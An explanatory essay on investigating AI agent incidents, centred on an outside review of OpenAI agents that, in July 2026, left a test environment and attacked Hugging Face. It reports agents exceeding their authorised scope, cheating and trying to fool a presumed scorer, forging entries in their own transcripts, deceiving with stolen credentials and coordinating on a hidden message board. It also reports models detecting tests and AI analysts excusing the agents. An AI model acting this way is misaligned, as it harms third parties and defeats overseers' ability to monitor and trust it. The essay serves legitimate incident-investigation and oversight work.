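A re-run can also fail because the model recognises it as artificial. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, studied 2,544 runs of Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model referred to the evaluation setup in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 sometimes wrote about a grader that did not exist.

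Noticing a test doesn't always change how a model behaves. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that finds its surroundings artificial from one that works out what the researchers are measuring and adjusts to it. In the funding email task, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. But that comparison relies on what the model wrote, and noticing the test may also have affected runs where the model didn't mention it. Investigators of a real incident have an advantage because they can start from the original transcript instead of an invented scenario.

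### When a re-run finds nothing

If the harmful action does not reappear, the model may have declined it, or the re-run may never have reached the point of decision. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate the two:

P(harm) = P(the model resolves the conflict) × P(harm, given that it does).

A harm rate of 4% could mean that the model faced the choice in every run and refused in 96% of them, or that it faced the choice in only 8% of runs and caused harm in half of those. The second model is much more dangerous in any situation that makes the choice obvious. Jaipersaud and Creager tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, with tasks that ranged from a direct question to a mailbox in which it had to discover the conflict. In the agent tasks, low harm rates were mostly due to runs that never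 reached a decision, and the harm rate fell as the model had to discover more.

Investigators can guard against this with a positive control, a case where they know the behaviour should appear. In the Kimi study, they could have instructed a copy of the model to hide its workaround and checked whether it chose the narrow review. If that copy chose the broad review, the test could not have detected concealment.

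*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also proposes a way to test the investigators. In one example, an agent has to repay a friend. One copy receives secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by a single letter. Another copy tries to repay the friend, and the researchers then edit its transcript so that the wrong address appears everywhere. Both transcripts end in the same payment. A good investigation should blame the first copy and clear the second, and repeating this with many such pairs would show how often investigators get it wrong.

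## Independent review of the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, during internal tests, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. But it had restricted access to the model behind most of that behaviour, so the researchers could not re-run it. They also had far more transcripts than they could read.

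Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt was on contract to METR. The three published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI. It arrived on the evening of 29 July and started with about 80 transcripts. When it asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 others and a full copy of the unauthorised message board that the agents had used to communicate. The copy arrived late on the last day. OpenAI invited the team back for two days from 5 August and for another two from 15 August.

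The extra visits mattered because the first transcripts were a poor sample. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the author of only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

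For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search for agents that had used the main board during the week of the attack. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, all with the models' raw reasoning. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for six more. It concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%.

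The team learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. It also found that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a phase of a joint project, was part of an agent's name. If the team had stopped on 31 July, its account would have been less complete and wrong in places.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts were as long as 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, three people reading full-time would need about 13 years. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, and produced well over a thousand pages. The three people read many of the agents' 70,000-plus messages and files, but in the transcripts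 they read mainly the passages that the AI analysts had picked out.

### Why the agents joined the attack

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, in early accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

The team came to a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for how they got the answers. Although OpenAI was not running any such check, the agents spent most of their joint effort trying to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

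The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' reasoning traces. The AI analysts labelled the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, so at least 86 showed both. When the analysts had to name one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Because most agents showed both interests, this split depends heavily on the analysts' judgment, and the team had no time to check the labels carefully. The few agents that started the attack may also have had different reasons from those that joined in its busiest hour.

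METR calls its answers preliminary, and some have much better support than others.

| Finding | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack | AI search of all the transcripts | Possible errors by the AI analysts |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Explicit remarks in several runs | A search of only 10 to 30 transcripts |
| The most common aim was to learn about the scorer | AI labels for 100 agents | Overlapping reasons and little human checking |
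| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | AI searches that found a few mild cases | AI analysts that tended to excuse the agents |
| No agent tried to alert a person | AI search that found three to six agents considering it | Possible missed cases |

The best-supported finding is that at least some agents knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had mostly described its real targets as simulated. The number of OpenAI's agents that knew is less certain. The team saw no agent decide that the attack was a proper part of its task, but up to about 10% of agents could still have thought so if the team checked 30 transcripts, or up to 26% if it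 checked only 10.

The team's account also leaves open why so many agents cooperated. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to work with other agents in some situations. That might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board, but the agreement with OpenAI did not cover training.

The test itself probably contributed. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This pattern is consistent with impossible tasks leading to cheating, but a proper test would give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still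 cheated.

The team could not run that test because about 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. Locking up such a model is understandable, but it deprived the reviewers of the best way to check whether the reasons in the traces affected what the agents did. If OpenAI has kept the weights, a later investigation could still run the test.

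### AI analysts that excused the agents

The AI analysts often took the side of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval "from the board". That approval came from the other attackers on the message board.

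The analysts made ordinary mistakes too. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Albergotti quotes Greenblatt as half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation".

This bias weakens some findings more than others. The finding that agents knew they were breaking the rules is fairly safe, because a reader that makes excuses for agents is unlikely to invent evidence against them. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less safe, because a charitable reader would tend to miss such cases. The team also suspected that the AI analysts had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so its descriptions of the agents' joint projects may be somewhat too dramatic.

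GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the attacking agents had used the same model. The team noticed no lies in its analysis but was not confident it would have caught them. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, asked whether OpenAI had let the team use another company's model or an open one. A second model would have been a useful check, especially on the passages about deception. The team could also have judged a few dozen randomly chosen passages itself, without seeing the AI's verdicts, and counted how often its verdicts differed from the AI's.

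METR accepts that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but points out that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

### False entries in the transcripts

The team found false entries in 96 transcripts, or just over 7%. In these, an agent had either made it look as if it had run a different command or altered a command's output. All the examples were small and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

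The real number is probably higher, because the AI search missed at least one case the team already knew about. A very good forgery might also leave no evidence. The team doubts there were any such forgeries, since it would have expected to see some mediocre attempts as well. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same AI analysts noticing any mediocre attempts.

The forgeries affected the record of what agents did. The team also searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning and found none, so the forgeries cast more doubt on that record than on the agents' stated reasons. In an October post, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system.

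### Seven questions and a right to redact

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions before the review began. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed.

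OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team could not investigate either of these activities, or assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a repeat.

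Before publication, OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and limited the report to thirty direct quotations from reasoning traces. The review team's private version had more than a hundred, so the team paraphrased some of the rest. The team could describe these terms in general, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust the team on this, but that is much better than not knowing whether something important is missing.

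The team also admitted that a non-contractual pressure influenced its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. The team stands by its substantive claims, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been blunter without that pressure.

### What OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outsiders could see

Three accounts of the incident exist, and each draws on different evidence.

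| Investigator | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own systems, staff and records, going back to May | It was investigating itself |
| Hugging Face | Its own servers, which showed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | The main model, OpenAI's infrastructure, and events outside the agreed dates |

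Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. Forlini reports that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. One of OpenAI's internal monitors raised an alert on 19 July, and by the next day the company had evidence that its own agents were the attackers. Hugging Face could not have learned from its servers alone that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

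The accounts can confirm each other in places. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access then. The outside team relied on the two companies' timelines for the technical details of the break-in.

Outsiders examined the agents' conduct in some detail, but only OpenAI has assessed its own conduct and explained why it took so long to notice. Its technical report begins with the agents' activity in May, and Forlini quotes the company's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The outside team did not see this report before publication and did not check its claims.

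Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside team summarises the instructions, which told agents to use only the intended method, but exact wording can matter a lot, as it did in the blackmail test.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that in July Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. Other researchers could repeat the analysis using different models if they had the full transcripts, but with only thirty quotations they can do little more than judge whether the quotations fit the conclusions.

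### Whether the review was independent

Several commenters on LessWrong thought the word "independent" was misleading. One argued that no other industry would use it for a report that the company under investigation could redact. OpenAI also controlled access to the evidence and could decline to invite the same people next time. In this commenter's view, the company got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. Another objected to the small team, the narrow questions and the use of an AI model that had taken part in the attack. Both criticized the terms OpenAI set, and the first praised the team's work.

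In reply, another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate. METR says that OpenAI's staff answered questions openly and that the review "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI did not pay for the review. It switched off filters that had blocked the AI analysts from reading about hacking, and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

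The return visits largely resolve the complaint that OpenAI had hand-picked the evidence, at least for the week in question. The share of relevant activity that the team could see rose from roughly 30% to more than 90%, and the team checked this itself. But the team had no right to those visits. On 3 August it asked for a broader set of data and offered to proceed without it if it could say so in the report. OpenAI at first chose the second option because collecting the data would take too long. OpenAI changed its mind about a week later, after its own check confirmed how much was missing.

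The visits do not address the complaints about the questions and the redactions, so it seems fair to call this an outside review that OpenAI permitted. The team's factual findings deserve a good deal of trust, particularly those that embarrassed the company. Nobody outside OpenAI was allowed to examine its safeguards, so the lack of findings about them is not evidence that they were adequate.

The free credits are probably a smaller threat to METR's independence than they appear. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, so it could presumably have paid for the $400,000 in credits itself, whereas it had no other source for the transcripts.

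### The powers of a transport safety board

One of the critics on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the NTSB, the safety board that investigated the Tempe crash. Arnold and Llerena, who had questioned whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all, made a similar proposal in the Guardian in September. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, because no existing agency had both the authority and the expertise.

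| | Review at OpenAI | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to begin | OpenAI's agreement | Federal law |
| Evidence | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | Subpoenas, and a duty on aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Chosen by the board |
| Outside experts | The reviewers themselves | Hired by the board when needed |
| Publication | Subject to OpenAI's redactions | The board's own report and recommendations |

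The NTSB works closely with the companies it investigates. A manufacturer can become a "party" to an investigation and help establish the facts, but it must follow the board's rules. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company released information about the crash without permission, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn. In the OpenAI review, the company could have dismissed the investigators.

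To protect companies' legitimate interests, Arnold and Llerena would limit the new body's powers. An investigation would start only after a clear trigger and would cover only the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that companies did not face several inquiries into the same facts. The agency could bring in outside experts such as METR.

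Such a body could have demanded the records from May, questioned the staff responsible for monitoring, and ordered OpenAI to make the main model available under secure conditions. It would still have had too many transcripts to read, and would probably have needed AI analysts with the same weaknesses. Investigators with legal powers also still need the company's help. In the Tempe investigation, for example, Uber tested the newer software.

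Like compulsory reporting, a federal body might make companies less forthcoming. OpenAI's researchers spoke freely to a team they had invited, but they might have brought lawyers to meet one with subpoenas. American law partly addresses this problem for the NTSB by barring its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Arnold and Llerena's proposal, as Common Dreams describes it, protects confidential information but includes no such rule.

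### METR's proposal for future investigations

METR published its own proposal on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. Two months earlier, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

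A comparison with the August review shows how far that review fell short of METR's own standard.

| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| See complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Most of the relevant transcripts for one week |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
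| Ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Outside the agreed questions |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour and trace its origin | Outside the agreed questions |
| Judge whether the company's remedies would work | Outside the agreed questions |

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This applies the but-for test to training. It could show whether rewards for working with other agents had made the attack more likely, which reading transcripts could not, but retraining a large model would be very expensive.

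METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner by doing narrower ones. The August review was largely of this narrower kind. It was most useful for correcting the early story about stolen answers and showing how many agents took part. Nobody has yet published the longer investigation that would explain how the behaviour arose.

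The proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings, and METR has since worked under varying terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and they expect different terms in future. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. This right doesn't restore the missing evidence, but it makes it harder for a company to suppress a finding without readers knowing.

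### The Senate hearing and the inquiry into Anthropic

In September, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate its role in the attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, including how the company had responded to the attack, a subject the outside team had not been allowed to assess.

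At the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His written testimony covers the OpenAI incident, similar patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents. Senate committees could subpoena documents that OpenAI had kept from the outside team, but Congress has few staff who could analyse a transcript.

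Outsiders have since examined one of the subjects that the August agreement excluded. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in the system. This supports the view that the August review set a useful precedent, although OpenAI again had to agree to the test.

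METR has also been looking into the incidents involving Anthropic's agents. By 23 November 2026, that inquiry had brought the fourth serious incident to light, but METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report on the inquiry. Until a report appears, the public account of why Anthropic's agents attacked real systems comes from Anthropic.
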